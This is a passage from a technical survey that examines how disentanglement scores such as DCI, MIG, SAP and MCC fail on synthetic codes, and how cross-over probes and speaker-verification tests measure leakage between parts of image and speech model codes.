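To find out which scores are wrong, Carbonneau and colleagues used a formula instead of a trained model to compute the code from randomly drawn factor values. They therefore knew how modular, compact and explicit the code was.

One experiment gradually replaced a perfect code with noise. Each of eight dimensions was (1 − α) times its factor plus α times a random number, with 20,000 samples and 100 repetitions. At α = 1 the code is pure noise and every score should be 0, but DCI with a lasso regressor gave more than 0.3 for both modularity and compactness. The lasso penalty pushes many of the probe's weights to zero even when the probe predicts badly, so the few that remain look like clean links between dimensions and factors. The Modularity score was also too high, because it ignores how little information the code contains about the factors in total.

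At moderate noise, each dimension still depends on only one factor, so modularity and compactness should stay high while explicitness falls. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores stayed high, but the information-based scores dropped because noise moves values into neighbouring bins and lowers the estimated mutual information. A low MIG can therefore result from either a noisy code or a non-compact one.

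In the mixing experiment, each dimension was (1 − α) times its own factor plus α times a neighbouring factor. At α = 0.5 every dimension depends equally on two factors, but the β-VAE score was still perfect. Fixing a factor reduces the variation in a distinctive pair of dimensions, which is enough for the classifier to identify the factor. Several gap-based scores erred in the other direction, falling to 0 as if every dimension mixed all eight factors. DCI fell steadily but stayed above 0, which is more appropriate for a code that is only partly mixed.

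The experiment is meant to keep explicitness perfect, but it doesn't quite do so at the halfway point. With an even number of factors, adding 0.1 to every other factor and subtracting 0.1 from the rest leaves the half-and-half code unchanged, so the code no longer fully determines the factors. Julka and colleagues repeated the test with six factors and found that the explicitness part of their EDI score dropped at that point while DCI's stayed high. They list this as a difference between the scores, but EDI's drop is correct.

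Carbonneau and colleagues also tested codes that are modular but not compact. They encoded each of four angles in two dimensions, either as its sine and cosine or as two identical copies.

| Score | Sine and cosine | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI modularity, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI compactness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DCI modularity, lasso | 0.8 | 1.0 |
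| DCI explicitness, lasso | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIG-sup | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Modularity score | 1.0 | 1.0 |

MIG is 0 for the sine-and-cosine code because both dimensions carry about the same amount of information on the angle. SAP happens to be 0.6 because it is the gap between two linear fits: a straight line through the sine explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variation in the angle, and a straight line through the cosine explains none. The cosine therefore counts as irrelevant, although recovering the angle requires it. MIG-sup falls to 0.7, even though no dimension mixes factors, because the sine alone usually leaves two candidates for the angle. It gives only 2.32 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of the ten angles.

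Two further experiments are closer to real data. In one, each dimension followed its factor along an increasingly steep but always rising curve. The code stayed perfect, but SAP and the explicitness part of lasso DCI fell because they fit straight lines. Most scores that sort values into equal-width bins also fell, because the curve puts most samples in the middle bins.

In the other case, the code held eight factors perfectly, but the evaluator had labels for only some of them. The Modularity score, MIG-sup, the IRS and Z-max variance all dropped, although the code had not changed. The Modularity score and MIG-sup count dimensions that encode unlabelled factors as failures, and the IRS and Z-max variance work only if every factor is labelled. This weakness is serious for speech, because nobody has a complete list of what makes a voice recognisable, and recordings also vary with the microphone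 and the room.

### Bad codes with high scores

Sepliarskaia and colleagues used counterexamples to test disentanglement scores. They required a score to be high for every code that has the property it measures and low for every code that lacks it. One counterexample is enough to show that a score fails one of these requirements.

Their counterexample for the FactorVAE score has three independent factors, a, b and c, each following a standard bell curve, and three dimensions:

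- z1 = 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.5c
- z2 = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.5c
- z3 = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.6c

Every dimension is a blend of all three factors, so the code is far from modular. The FactorVAE score depends on which dimension's variance shrinks most when a factor is fixed. Fixing a removes 38% of the variance of z1 (0.25 out of 0.66) and about 24% of the variance of z2 and z3. Fixing b removes 38% from z2 and about 24% from z1 and z3. Fixing c removes 38% from z1 and z2 but 53% from z3. Each factor therefore has a different dimension that shrinks most, and Sepliarskaia and colleagues report a score of 1. The score doesn't take into account how much more that dimension shrinks than the others.

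SAP breaks both requirements because it can score a disentangled code low and an entangled code high. If two factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and each dimension is the 15th power of one factor, the code is modular, compact and fully informative, because an odd power can be undone. But a straight-line fit explains only (1/17)² ÷ (1/3 × 1/31), or 32%, of the variation in each factor, so SAP is 0.32. Another code stores both factors and adds a third dimension with the sum of their 25th powers. Its reported SAP is 0.98. The R² formula gives about 0.90, which is still high for a code with a dimension that mixes both factors.

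DCI disentanglement reached 0.957 in an example with two factors and two dimensions. One dimension captured the first factor fully, and the other captured only 0.09 of the second factor and 0.01 of the first. DCI weights each dimension by its total importance, so the first dimension determines nearly the whole score. This counterexample is less damaging than the FactorVAE one because DCI's informativeness score would show that the code has almost lost the second factor. The example mainly counts against papers that report only the disentanglement score.

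Of the five scores they analysed, only MIG met both requirements, and it did so for compactness. But the proof assumes that mutual information is known. In practice evaluators have to estimate it, and MIG fails at that step in Carbonneau and colleagues' experiments with noise and curved relations.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues then proposed their own score, 3CharM, which Carbonneau and colleagues call DCIMIG. For each dimension, it takes the information about the factor that dimension captures best and subtracts the information about the second-best factor. It adds up the results from the best dimension for each factor and divides by the total entropy of the factors. The score is meant to cover all three properties, but because it counts only one dimension per factor, a factor stored in two or four copies still gets 1.0.

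A score can even fall when a code improves. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) describes a case in which this happens to MIG, DCI and SAP. A simple version for MIG starts with the number from 1 to 4 that encodes both colour and shape, next to an empty dimension, which gives a MIG of 1. If the empty dimension then encodes shape cleanly, the code gains a dimension devoted to one factor. But shape now has two equally informative dimensions, so its gap drops to 0 and MIG falls to 0.5.

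### Factors that survive the removal of their dimensions

All these tests use artificial codes. *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice* (Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2023) introduces a check for trained codes, called latent decimation. If a score indicates that one dimension holds a factor, deleting that dimension should make the factor unpredictable.

They used diSpeech, a set of synthetic vowels with five factors: the pitch, the rate at which it fades, and the first three formants (the vocal tract resonances that distinguish vowels). Each factor has 15 possible values. They tried a range of models and presented the best, a β-TCVAE (a VAE whose training penalises dependence between dimensions) with eight dimensions. They computed DCI with boosted trees. In the importance matrix, a single dimension accounted for 99% of the importance for the first formant,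 100% for the second and 98% for the third. Pitch and fade rate were poorly separated.

The procedure removes the most important dimension for a factor, trains a new predictor on the rest, recalculates the importances, and repeats until one dimension is left. All three formants remained predictable with what Zhang and colleagues call decent accuracy after the supposedly essential dimension was removed. The order of importance also changed. For the first formant, dimension 7 started second but ranked first only after five removals.

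The likely reason is that boosted trees pick the most useful dimension at each split, so they rarely pick one that holds a less precise version of the same information. That dimension's importance is then close to zero even though it contains information about the factor. The DCI matrix therefore describes which dimensions one predictor used, and a different predictor, or someone deliberately trying to extract the factor, could use others.

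Zhang and colleagues then computed the matrix from mutual information, as a share of each factor's entropy. The main dimensions held 79%, 84% and 74% of the information about the three formants. For the first formant, two other dimensions held 14% and 9%, and the shares for all eight dimensions added up to 111%, so some of the information must be in more than one dimension.

R² can be high after decimation even when little information about the factor is left. If a value is spread evenly over a range, one bit is enough to identify which half it lies in, and that already explains 75% of its variation. A factor with 15 equally common values has 3.9 bits, so the main dimension could still hold most of the information when R² after decimation is high. The leftover information may not matter to someone who wants a knob that controls one formant, but it does matter to someone who wants to delete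 a factor such as speaker identity, because a rough version of the factor remains.

The test covered synthetic vowels with five known factors, which are very different from recorded speech. Zhang and colleagues report the same trends on synthetic image sets with several other models.

### Bins, regressors, sample size and code length

A score's settings can change its value as much as the model does. For information-based scores, the main setting is the number of bins. Bins that are too wide hide differences within them, while bins that are too narrow for the number of samples make unrelated variables appear related. For two unrelated variables with ten bins each, the usual estimate of mutual information from 100 samples is about 0.7 bits, a fifth of each variable's 3.3 bits of entropy. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is below 0.01 bits.

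*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* varied the number of bins used to compute its two scores, RMIG and JEMMIG. RMIG was low with few bins and leveled off above 200 bins. JEMMIG kept rising, since finer bins always increase the joint entropy. The models' ranking stayed the same, which suggests that rankings can be trusted if everyone uses the same number of bins, while values from papers with different bin counts can't be compared.

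*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) also found that two estimators gave different values but ranked the methods consistently. Neither estimator uses bins. One is based on a neural network and the other on distances between neighbouring samples. However, each paper tested only a handful of methods, and *A Sober Look* found that rankings changed when it switched between more dissimilar kinds of estimate.

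Scores also depend on where the bin edges lie. Yang and colleagues put equal numbers of samples in each of their 20 bins. A curve that always rises keeps the samples in the same order, so they stay in the same bins. Equal-count bins therefore avoid the problem with steep curves that Carbonneau and colleagues found with equal-width bins, but they are still sensitive to noise.

Predictor-based scores depend on the regressor, and regressors other than the lasso can also distort them. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that a random forest overfits without careful cross-validation, which inflates explicitness and lowers modularity and compactness.

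To measure how many samples each score needs, they also generated codes from random mixtures of factors and compared each score on the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples with its value on 100,000. Most scores were reasonably close with 1,000 samples. But DCI with a random forest and the FactorVAE score could still be off by about 0.03 at 10,000, so a lead of 0.02 between two models is weak evidence that one is better. The information-based scores needed fewer samples.

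*A Sober Look* ranked the scores differently, with the FactorVAE score and the IRS needing the fewest labelled examples. It tested whether each score ranked many models in the same order in two runs, which is possible even if all the score's values are off by a similar amount. In both papers, 100 labelled examples gave unstable results, and for hand-labelled recordings 100 may be all that's available.

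Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the correlations. MCC is common in research on when a model can provably recover the true factors. Of the 62 papers they reviewed from that field, 25 used MCC and two used DCI. MCC was 0.83 for a code of pure noise with half as many dimensions as samples, because the matching step searches for the strongest correlations, and in a small sample some are strong by chance. They advise against MCC when the number of dimensions exceeds a tenth of the number of samples.

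This rule is rough. It would exclude a code with 64 dimensions and 500 samples, although their formula for the score of a noise code, √(2 ln m / n) for m dimensions and n samples, gives only about 0.13 in that case. Their advice to report the score of a random code of the same size next to the real result is more useful, because it shows readers how much of the score is chance.

MCC also fails when the factors are correlated. Joshi and colleagues mixed the factors linearly and kept the mixing fixed while they raised the factors' correlation. MCC rose towards 1, as if the code were disentangled, because a blend of two nearly identical quantities is nearly identical to each of them. DCI disentanglement instead stayed near 0 for almost any mixing, so it couldn't separate a partly mixed code from a useless one.

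Another weakness of DCI is that its disentanglement score can rise with code length even when the code is no less mixed. Joshi and colleagues built codes in which every dimension was a linear mixture of five factors. DCI disentanglement was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors, and about 0.80 with ten times as many. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion by calculation, deriving an expected DCI for a code that is not disentangled of 30.7% with 3 dimensions and 99.9% with 1,000. The derivation simplifies how boosted trees assign importance, so the exact figures are illustrative, but the cause is the same in practice. Boosted trees rely mostly on a few dimensions per factor, and in a long code the trees for different factors seldom use the same ones.

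This weakens the previous section's comparison between Yang and colleagues' robot model and earlier models. The robot model has 18 times as many dimensions as factors, so its lead on DCI is convincing only if the earlier models had codes of similar length. Carbonneau and colleagues' 36 β-VAEs also varied in code length, from 2 to 64 dimensions, so some of the disagreement between rankings may come from how differently the scores respond to length.

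### What the proposed remedies repair

The most common advice is to report modularity, compactness and explicitness separately. Eastwood and Williams, Ridgeway and Mozer, and Carbonneau and colleagues all recommend this, and the evidence supports them. Separate scores would show that the code with a DCI of 0.957 had lost a factor, and that the sine-and-cosine code lacks only compactness. Carbonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting each factor separately, with the average and spread over several runs. In the diSpeech model, an average over factors would have hidden the difference between the three well-separated formants and the two badly separated pitch factors.

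Reporting separate scores doesn't help when each one is wrong. DCI computes both its modularity and compactness scores from the importance matrix, and latent decimation revealed flaws in that matrix.

Scores with few settings leave less room for accident or for choosing a flattering value, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. MIG has little to adjust apart from its bins, and it was one of the weaker scores on noise and on factors that need two dimensions. DCI with a random forest has many settings and did best overall in Carbonneau and colleagues' experiments. It is better to choose the score that fits the expected relation between factors and code, and publish every setting, than to prefer scores with few settings.

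Using one implementation for everyone removes differences in bins, regressors and sample size, and the bin experiments suggest that this makes rankings more stable. But it risks a shared bias, since everyone who uses the same boosted trees misses the same duplicated information. *A Sober Look* therefore recommends computing the DCI summary from both tree importances and mutual information. Where the two disagree, the trees probably ignored something, as in the diSpeech model.

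Newer scores mostly fix the estimation step. Zhang and colleagues' MIDCI applies the DCI formulas to the mutual information matrix. Across models with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, its ranking of dimensions was on average closer than DCI's to the ranking found by decimation, though DCI's was closer for a few complicated factors in image datasets, such as rotation. MIDCI also measures one dimension at a time, so it misses information that appears only when two dimensions are combined.

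In Julka and colleagues' tests, EDI stayed at 1 on steep curves and was steadier under noise than DCI. They also tried codes in which one dimension held two factors, where modularity should be near 0. EDI gave 0.43, which was lower than DCI's 0.57 and the Modularity score's 0.75 but still far too high. EDI's explicitness part needs more samples than most scores do, and the neural network it uses instead of bins brings back some of the settings that the design was meant to remove. EDI also did not end the disagreement between scores. On 45 models trained on pictures of a room, EDI agreed with most other scores, while DCI agreed with few of them and MIG disagreed with nearly all. Julka and colleagues suspect that DCI needed more tuning, which is one of the problems they set out to solve.

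Disentanglement is still hard to measure when factors are correlated. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) proposes two scores for this case, minimality and sufficiency, but they also depend on the number of bins. More bins made them less sensitive to correlation between factors in one experiment, and made minimality more sensitive to irrelevant information in another. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² from a linear probe when factors are correlated, because it stayed stable in their tests. But R² only measures how well a linear rule can recover the factors. It is just as high for a code that blends every factor in every dimension, so it can't measure modularity.

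None of the scores correctly handles a factor that can be computed from several others. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance. A code that stores current and resistance loses no information by leaving out voltage. But even nonlinear probes failed to detect this redundancy, and the scores fell as if information were missing.

Zhang and Sugiyama's scores avoid the problems with probes and bins, but a rotated code, such as the sum-and-difference code, fails their test as well as the others.

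## Testing whether each part of a code predicts only its own factor

Most of the scores so far measure dimensions one at a time, which doesn't suit a part that spreads its factor over dozens of dimensions. Researchers test such parts by training probes to predict each factor from each whole part. Predicting a factor from a part meant for another factor is called cross-over prediction, and in a well-separated code it does no better than guessing.

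### The cross-over table

The results fit in a table with a row for each part and a column for each factor. For a speech code with two parts, it looks like this:

| | Predicting the speaker | Predicting the words |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker part | distillation | leakage |
| Words part | leakage | distillation |

Each probe on the diagonal predicts a factor from the part of the code meant for it, so good predictions there mean good distillation. Good predictions off the diagonal mean that information about a factor has leaked into a part meant for another.

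To fill in the table, the evaluator freezes the encoder and computes the code of every labelled example. For each cell, the evaluator trains a new probe to predict one factor from one part, then measures its error on held-out examples. All the probes need the same design and training budget. If the probes off the diagonal were linear and those on it were deep networks, a model would look better separated than it is. Parts of different sizes cause a similar problem, since a probe with 128 inputs can use more information than a probe with 16.

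Each column also needs reference scores. One is the best score possible without looking at the code, which comes from always guessing the most common class for a category or the average for a quantity. Another useful reference is the same probe's score on the whole code, which shows how much information there was to separate.

The gap for a factor is the score from the intended part minus the score from the unintended part. Columns often have different units, so a gap in accuracy can't be compared with a gap in degrees. Expressing each error as a share of the guessing error solves this:

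share removed = 1 − (probe's error / guessing error)

A perfect probe removes 100% of the guessing error and a useless one removes about 0%. This percentage can be slightly negative if the probe learned patterns that don't hold for new examples.

### Shape and rotation

The term "cross-over" for these predictions comes from *Disentangling Domain and Content* (Iliescu, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2022), which uses "domain" for whatever a group of pictures has in common and "content" for whatever varies within the group. In one of its datasets, each picture shows cubes in a 3 by 3 by 3 grid, where each cell holds a cube with probability 1/6. The arrangement of cubes, or shape, is the domain. The content is the rotation, given by two viewing angles that are each spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees.

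The model trains on packs of about 12 pictures that show the same shape from different angles. One encoder averages over the pack and outputs a single domain code, and another outputs a content code for each picture. Each code has 16 numbers. During training, an extra network learns to predict whether two sets of content codes come from the same shape, and the content encoder learns to make this prediction impossible. Iliescu and colleagues call this training objective the domain-confusion loss.

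They then trained linear probes on each code and tested them on shapes that the model had never seen. The shape probe makes 27 yes-or-no predictions, one per cell. Its score is the average log probability it gave to the right answer, so 0 is perfect and more negative is worse. The rotation probe's score is its squared error, so lower is better.

| | Shape (log score) | Rotation (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
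| Domain code | −0.023 | 673.4 |
| Content code | −0.449 | 456.2 |
| Guessing | −0.451 | 671.3 |

Both guessing scores match hand calculations. Giving every cell a one-in-six chance of holding a cube scores −0.451, and always answering 45 degrees gives a squared error of 90²/12 = 675.

For shape, the domain code removes 95% of the guessing error and the content code removes 0.4%. For rotation, the content code removes only 32%, lowering the typical error from about 26 degrees to 21, and the domain code does slightly worse than guessing. Leakage is therefore close to zero for both factors, while distillation is excellent for shape and mediocre for rotation. The leakage figures alone would not show that the content code is a poor source for rotation, the one factor it is supposed to hold.

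Predicting rotation from the domain code is also a weaker test than it seems, because every picture in a pack shares one domain code. That code could contain at most the pack's average angle, which explains only a twelfth of the variation when a pack has 12 pictures. The main risk is shape leaking into the content code, and the domain-confusion loss reduced it. Without that loss, the content code removed 11% of the guessing error for shape instead of 0.4%, and 21% of the guessing error for rotation instead of 32%.

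A VAE, a β-TCVAE and a FactorVAE, each with 16 numbers for both factors, removed 11% to 16% of the error for rotation, which is worse than 32%, and about half of the error for shape. The low figures may be partly due to the linear probe, which misses any curved relation between code and angle. The content code may also represent the angle relative to a different starting point for each shape, because nothing in the training makes 30 degrees mean the same for two different arrangements. A stronger probe or a score for the whole code would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison includes neither.

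On pictures of 64 characters in 2,767 typefaces, the same model did well on both measures. Compared with guessing, predicting the typeface from the domain code reduced error by 82%, and predicting the character from the content code reduced it by 97%. Predicting the typeface from the content code, or the character from the domain code, reduced error by no more than about 2%. The scale of the character scores is unclear, because guessing among 64 equally likely characters should score −4.16, but the paper gives −0.473. Comparisons among the character scores are still informative.

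### Adding a ceiling

A score for the whole code shows whether a weak result on the diagonal comes from the split or from information that the encoder never made available. Bertoin and Rachelson (2021), in *Disentanglement by Cyclic Reconstruction*, include one. Their model learns from labelled pictures and divides its code into a task part, meant for the label, and a style part, meant for everything else. Training penalises the encoder whenever a network can predict one part from the other. For the 3D Shapes dataset, with its synthetic pictures of an object in a room, the label is the object's shape. They trained classifiers with one hidden layer of 32 units on each part and measured their accuracy:

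| | Shape | Floor colour | Wall colour | Object colour | Scale | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole code | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Task part | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Style part | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.067 |

The style part contains nearly everything about scale that this probe can find, because its accuracy of 0.59 is close to the whole code's 0.60. Both are well below the 0.95 for wall colour. As a share of the whole code's improvement over guessing, the style part reaches 98% for scale and 82% for orientation. The task part reaches about 8% for orientation, so only a little information about orientation leaks into it.

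The choice of baseline for guessing can also make a part of the code appear to leak information when it doesn't. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the style part predicted the digit with an accuracy of 0.17. Bertoin and Rachelson compare this with 0.10 for guessing at random among ten digits and conclude that the separation is not quite perfect. But almost a fifth of the digits in SVHN are 1s, so always answering "1" would score higher than 0.17.

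### Good distillation with total leakage

The rotation result combined low leakage with weak distillation, but a model can also combine high leakage with strong distillation. In *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) trained a model on handwritten digits with one part for the digit and a style part for everything else, such as slant and thickness. Clustering the pictures by the digit part assigned 99.15% of them to the right digit. But a linear probe on the style part also recovered the digit 100% of the time, so the gap between the parts was about zero.

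The standard check on style codes can fail to detect digit information in them. Training pushes the overall distribution of style codes towards a standard bell curve, and a good match is supposed to mean that style is independent of the digit. Suppose the style code is a single number, and cut the bell curve into ten slices of equal probability. If every image of a 0 has a code in the first slice, every image of a 1 has a code in the second, and so on, the codes can still form a perfect bell curve even though the style number determines the digit. Only a test that uses the digit labels, such as a probe, can detect this.

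Bach and colleagues tried several remedies that act on the encoder during training. Matching each digit's style codes to the bell curve separately lowered the probe's accuracy to 42.6%. Training the encoder against a classifier that predicts the digit lowered it to 21%, compared with 10% for chance. They ran each remedy once, so small differences between the results are uncertain.

They also probed four VAE-type models, with accuracy ranging from 74% to 93%. These figures are weaker evidence of leakage, since a plain VAE has no separate part for the digit and has to store it somewhere. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, shrinking the style part lowered the probe's accuracy from 86.9% to 44.0%. Bach and colleagues note that some of this drop may come from a weaker code overall rather than better separation.

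### When nobody has assigned the parts

Large pretrained models usually have no part reserved for any factor, so the evaluator has to find the parts before testing them. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, do this by estimating which directions in the code separate the classes of a factor. Those directions form the part for that factor, and everything outside them is the remainder. They then fill in four cells:

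| | The part's own factor | Another factor |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the part | retention (accuracy, high is good) | purity (error, high is good) |
| In the remainder | leakage (accuracy, low is good) | interference (error, low is good) |

Purity is high when the other factor cannot be predicted from the part. Interference is low when the other factor can still be predicted from the rest of the code after the part is removed. Each cell has a best and a worst possible value. For example, retention ranges from the accuracy of always guessing the most common class to the accuracy of a probe on the whole code.

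They tested this on BERT, a language model, with biographies labelled by gender and by 28 professions. Two methods each found a gender part that retained as much information about gender as the whole code. But logistic regression left a lot of gender information outside the part, while LEACE, a method designed to erase a factor, left almost none. High retention therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the code contains no information about the factor.

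The gender part did not predict profession, but the profession part partly predicted gender. The gender part has only one direction, which leaves little room for information about 28 professions, so its high purity is unsurprising. Both off-diagonal cells are necessary because one of the two tests may be easy to pass.

Naowarat and colleagues studied HuBERT, a speech model trained on unlabeled recordings. They looked for one part of its code that represented 39 speech sounds and another that represented speaker identity. To prevent overfitting, they used separate data for finding the parts, training the probes and testing them. The best methods concentrated the speech sounds in one part, with little speaker information mixed in. The speaker part worked much less well, leaving out much of the speaker information, because it was found using 40 speakers and tested on 40 different ones.

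Finding the part with the test speakers' own recordings made both retention and leakage nearly ideal. Using 1,172 other speakers helped only slightly. Making the part larger, up to 700 dimensions, helped more, but the larger part also contained more information about the speech sounds. A leakage test can therefore give far better results on familiar speakers than on new ones. Even LEACE, which guarantees no linear leakage on the data it was fitted to, leaked on unseen data.

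### Speaker verification as a cross-over test

A probe trained to name speakers can identify only the speakers in its training data. Speech researchers therefore often use speaker verification, which tests whether two recordings come from the same person. The evaluator computes a code for each recording and measures how similar the codes are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Pairs above a threshold count as the same speaker. Raising the threshold reduces the share of different-speaker pairs accepted but increases the share of same-speaker pairs rejected. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both shares at the threshold where they are equal, so 0% is perfect and 50% is guessing.

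Running this test on both parts fills the speaker column of the cross-over table. The speaker code should give a low EER, and the content code, which is meant to represent the words, should give an EER near 50%.

Chazaridis, Belal and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* to an autoencoder with two encoders, trained without transcripts or speaker labels. They assume that a voice changes slowly during a recording while the words change quickly. The content encoder uses instance normalisation, which removes overall statistics that reflect the voice and the microphone. The speaker encoder has to produce codes that can be predicted up to five steps ahead with a single matrix, which approximates a Koopman operator. Another penalty pulls the eigenvalues of this matrix towards 1, which favours codes that hardly change over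 time.

They compared their best run with published results on TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences, using 24 test speakers. The gap is the content EER minus the speaker EER, in percentage points.

| Model | Speaker code EER | Content code EER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSVAE | 4.78% | 17.84% | 13.1 |
| SKD | 4.46% | 26.78% | 22.3 |
| C-DSVAE | 4.03% | 31.81% | 27.8 |
| D-DSVAE | 3.25% | 38.83% | 35.6 |
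| Chazaridis and colleagues | 3.90% | 45.8% | 41.9 |

All five speaker codes identify voices about equally well, but the content codes differ widely in how well they do so. The models therefore differ mostly in leakage, which a table with only the speaker code's EER would not show.

The gap between the two EERs is a rough measure because a percentage point of EER does not always represent the same change in speaker separation. If the similarity scores of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs form two bell curves of equal width, the 4.78% EER of DSVAE's speaker code puts their centres 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the 17.84% EER of its content code puts them 1.8 apart. The content code therefore keeps more than half of the speaker code's separation. An EER of 45.8% would put the centres only 0.2 apart. Different failures can also produce the same gap, so papers should report both EERs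 with it.

On speaker verification, the new model compares less well with earlier models than its best run suggests. On VCTK, which has recordings from 110 speakers, its best run had a speaker equal error rate (EER) of 2.77%, slightly better than the 2.90% of an earlier model that also needs transcripts. But its average over five random starts was 3.44%. On TIMIT its average was 4.68%, worse than three of the four earlier models in the table. The evidence for low leakage is stronger. The content EER on TIMIT averaged 46.04% with a standard deviation of 0.59, and it was 45.94% in a larger test with 167 speakers.

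Chazaridis and colleagues also removed parts of the training objective. With instance normalisation but no Koopman penalties, the average content EER on TIMIT was still 43.39%, so the normalisation accounts for most of the low leakage. Adding only the prediction penalty made both codes worse, with a speaker EER of 7.15% and a content EER of 39.82%. Using the prediction and eigenvalue penalties together improved on normalisation alone.

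The study doesn't measure how well either code predicts the words, so its results don't show that the content code contains them or that the speaker code doesn't. The speaker code has 64 numbers for every time step, the same as the content code, so it has enough room for both the words and the speaker information. An empty content code would have an ideal EER of 50%. Training requires the two codes together to reconstruct the recording, but the speaker code could supply most of the information needed. Probes on both codes could test how well each one predicts speech sounds.

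An EER also depends on the system that compares the recordings. *Beyond EER* (2026) measured four verification systems on unaltered speech. Their EERs ranged from 2.60% to 4.81% with audio sampled at 16 kHz, and from 6.06% to 29.70% on the same test at 8 kHz, the traditional rate for telephone calls. A high EER may therefore result from a verifier that works poorly on the audio rather than from a lack of speaker information.

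*Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) found a similar problem with speech altered to hide the speaker. On speech from one anonymisation system, a verifier that relies mostly on timbre, the tone quality of a voice, had an EER of 47.8%, close to guessing. A different verifier had an EER of 34.2% on the same speech, and accent seems to be the main remaining clue to the speaker's identity. These tests used finished audio, but the same caution applies to content codes. An EER near 50% from a cosine comparison rules out only the speaker information that this comparison can use. An EER also measures only identity, whereas probes can look for other factors, such as the room acoustics that *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (2026) found in the speech part of an audio codec.

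### Leakage as a share of a classifier's evidence

Li, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability*, measure leakage by how much a speaker classifier relies on the content code. They average the output of one layer of a pretrained speech model over time to get a content code of 768 or 1,024 numbers, then append a speaker code of 192 numbers from a separate network built to recognise voices. They train the classifier on the combined list to identify which of 40 speakers is talking, until it makes no errors on its training data.

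Next they apply SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a classifier's output among its inputs. If φ is the credit of one input, the speaker residue is

R = (sum of |φ| over the content code) / (sum of |φ| over both codes)

An R of 0 means that the classifier relied on the speaker code alone. ContentVec, a model trained to remove speaker information from its content code, had the lowest residue of the models they tested, at 5.47%. Layer 21 of the large HuBERT model had the highest, at 18.82%, compared with 11.02% for layer 18. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) saw a related pattern with ordinary probes on 11 speech models. In the larger models, information that distinguishes speakers reappeared in the deep layers, which researchers had expected to hold mostly linguistic content.

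The residue is easy to compare between models because every classifier gets the same speaker code as a reference. But it measures how much a classifier used the content code, not how much speaker information that code contains. The attached speaker code is already enough to identify the speaker, so the classifier gains little from also using the content code. DCI has the same weakness when boosted trees don't use a redundant dimension.

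ContentVec illustrates the problem. Its residue is only 5.47%, but Li and colleagues also mention an earlier result in which a classifier could still identify 37.7% of speakers on VCTK from its codes, down from 73.7% for the model it improved on. If that test covered all 110 speakers, guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The residue can also be too high, because the content code has four or five times as many inputs as the speaker code, and many tiny, meaningless credits can add up. The comparison doesn't include a random content code of the same length, which would show how large this effect is.

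Li and colleagues also used the credits to try to remove speaker information from the content code. They added noise to each number in the code in proportion to its credit, which lowered the residue of layer 21 from 18.82% to 0.00%. The error rate of a speech recogniser that used the altered code rose from 2.11% to 2.30%, so the code still carried the words. The evidence that the speaker information is gone is much weaker, because the noise targets the same numbers that the measure relies on. The synthetic vowels in the previous section could still be predicted after their most important dimension was removed, and the same might be true of a voice. Training a new speaker classifier on the altered content code alone, which is an ordinary cross-over prediction, would settle whether any speaker information remains.

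### Spatial content codes and style vectors

Some image models store content as a stack of maps that preserve the layout of the image, and store style as a short vector. Probes are awkward to use on these models because the two parts differ greatly in size and the images often have no style labels. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (Liu, Thermos and colleagues, 2020) uses two measures that need no labels.

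One measure is distance correlation. For a set of images, the evaluator computes the distance between every pair of content codes and between every pair of style codes, centres both tables of distances, and correlates them. The result is high if images with similar content also tend to have similar styles, and 0 if content and style are independent. The result is also 0 if either part is empty, so the other measure, information over bias (IOB), tests whether each part contains information about the images. A decoder learns to rebuild the images from one part alone, and a second decoder of the same design learns to rebuild them from a constant input. IOB is the second decoder's error divided by the first's, so a value of 1 means the part does not help to rebuild the images.

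To check the measures, Liu and colleagues used the teapot pictures of Eastwood and Williams, with the teapot's outline as the content and its three colour values as the style. The distance correlation between content and style was 0.17 for these independent factors, and 0.53 when they replaced two of the colour values with the viewing angles, which also determine the outline. The measure therefore detects a strong overlap, but random content and style codes scored 0.13, so a value that low could mean a small leak or none.

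IOB was less reliable. It was 1.73 for the outline and 2.47 for the colours, but 1.41 for random content and 0.76 for random style, where it should be 1. In that test, the score could be off by 0.2 to 0.4 even when averaged over three runs.

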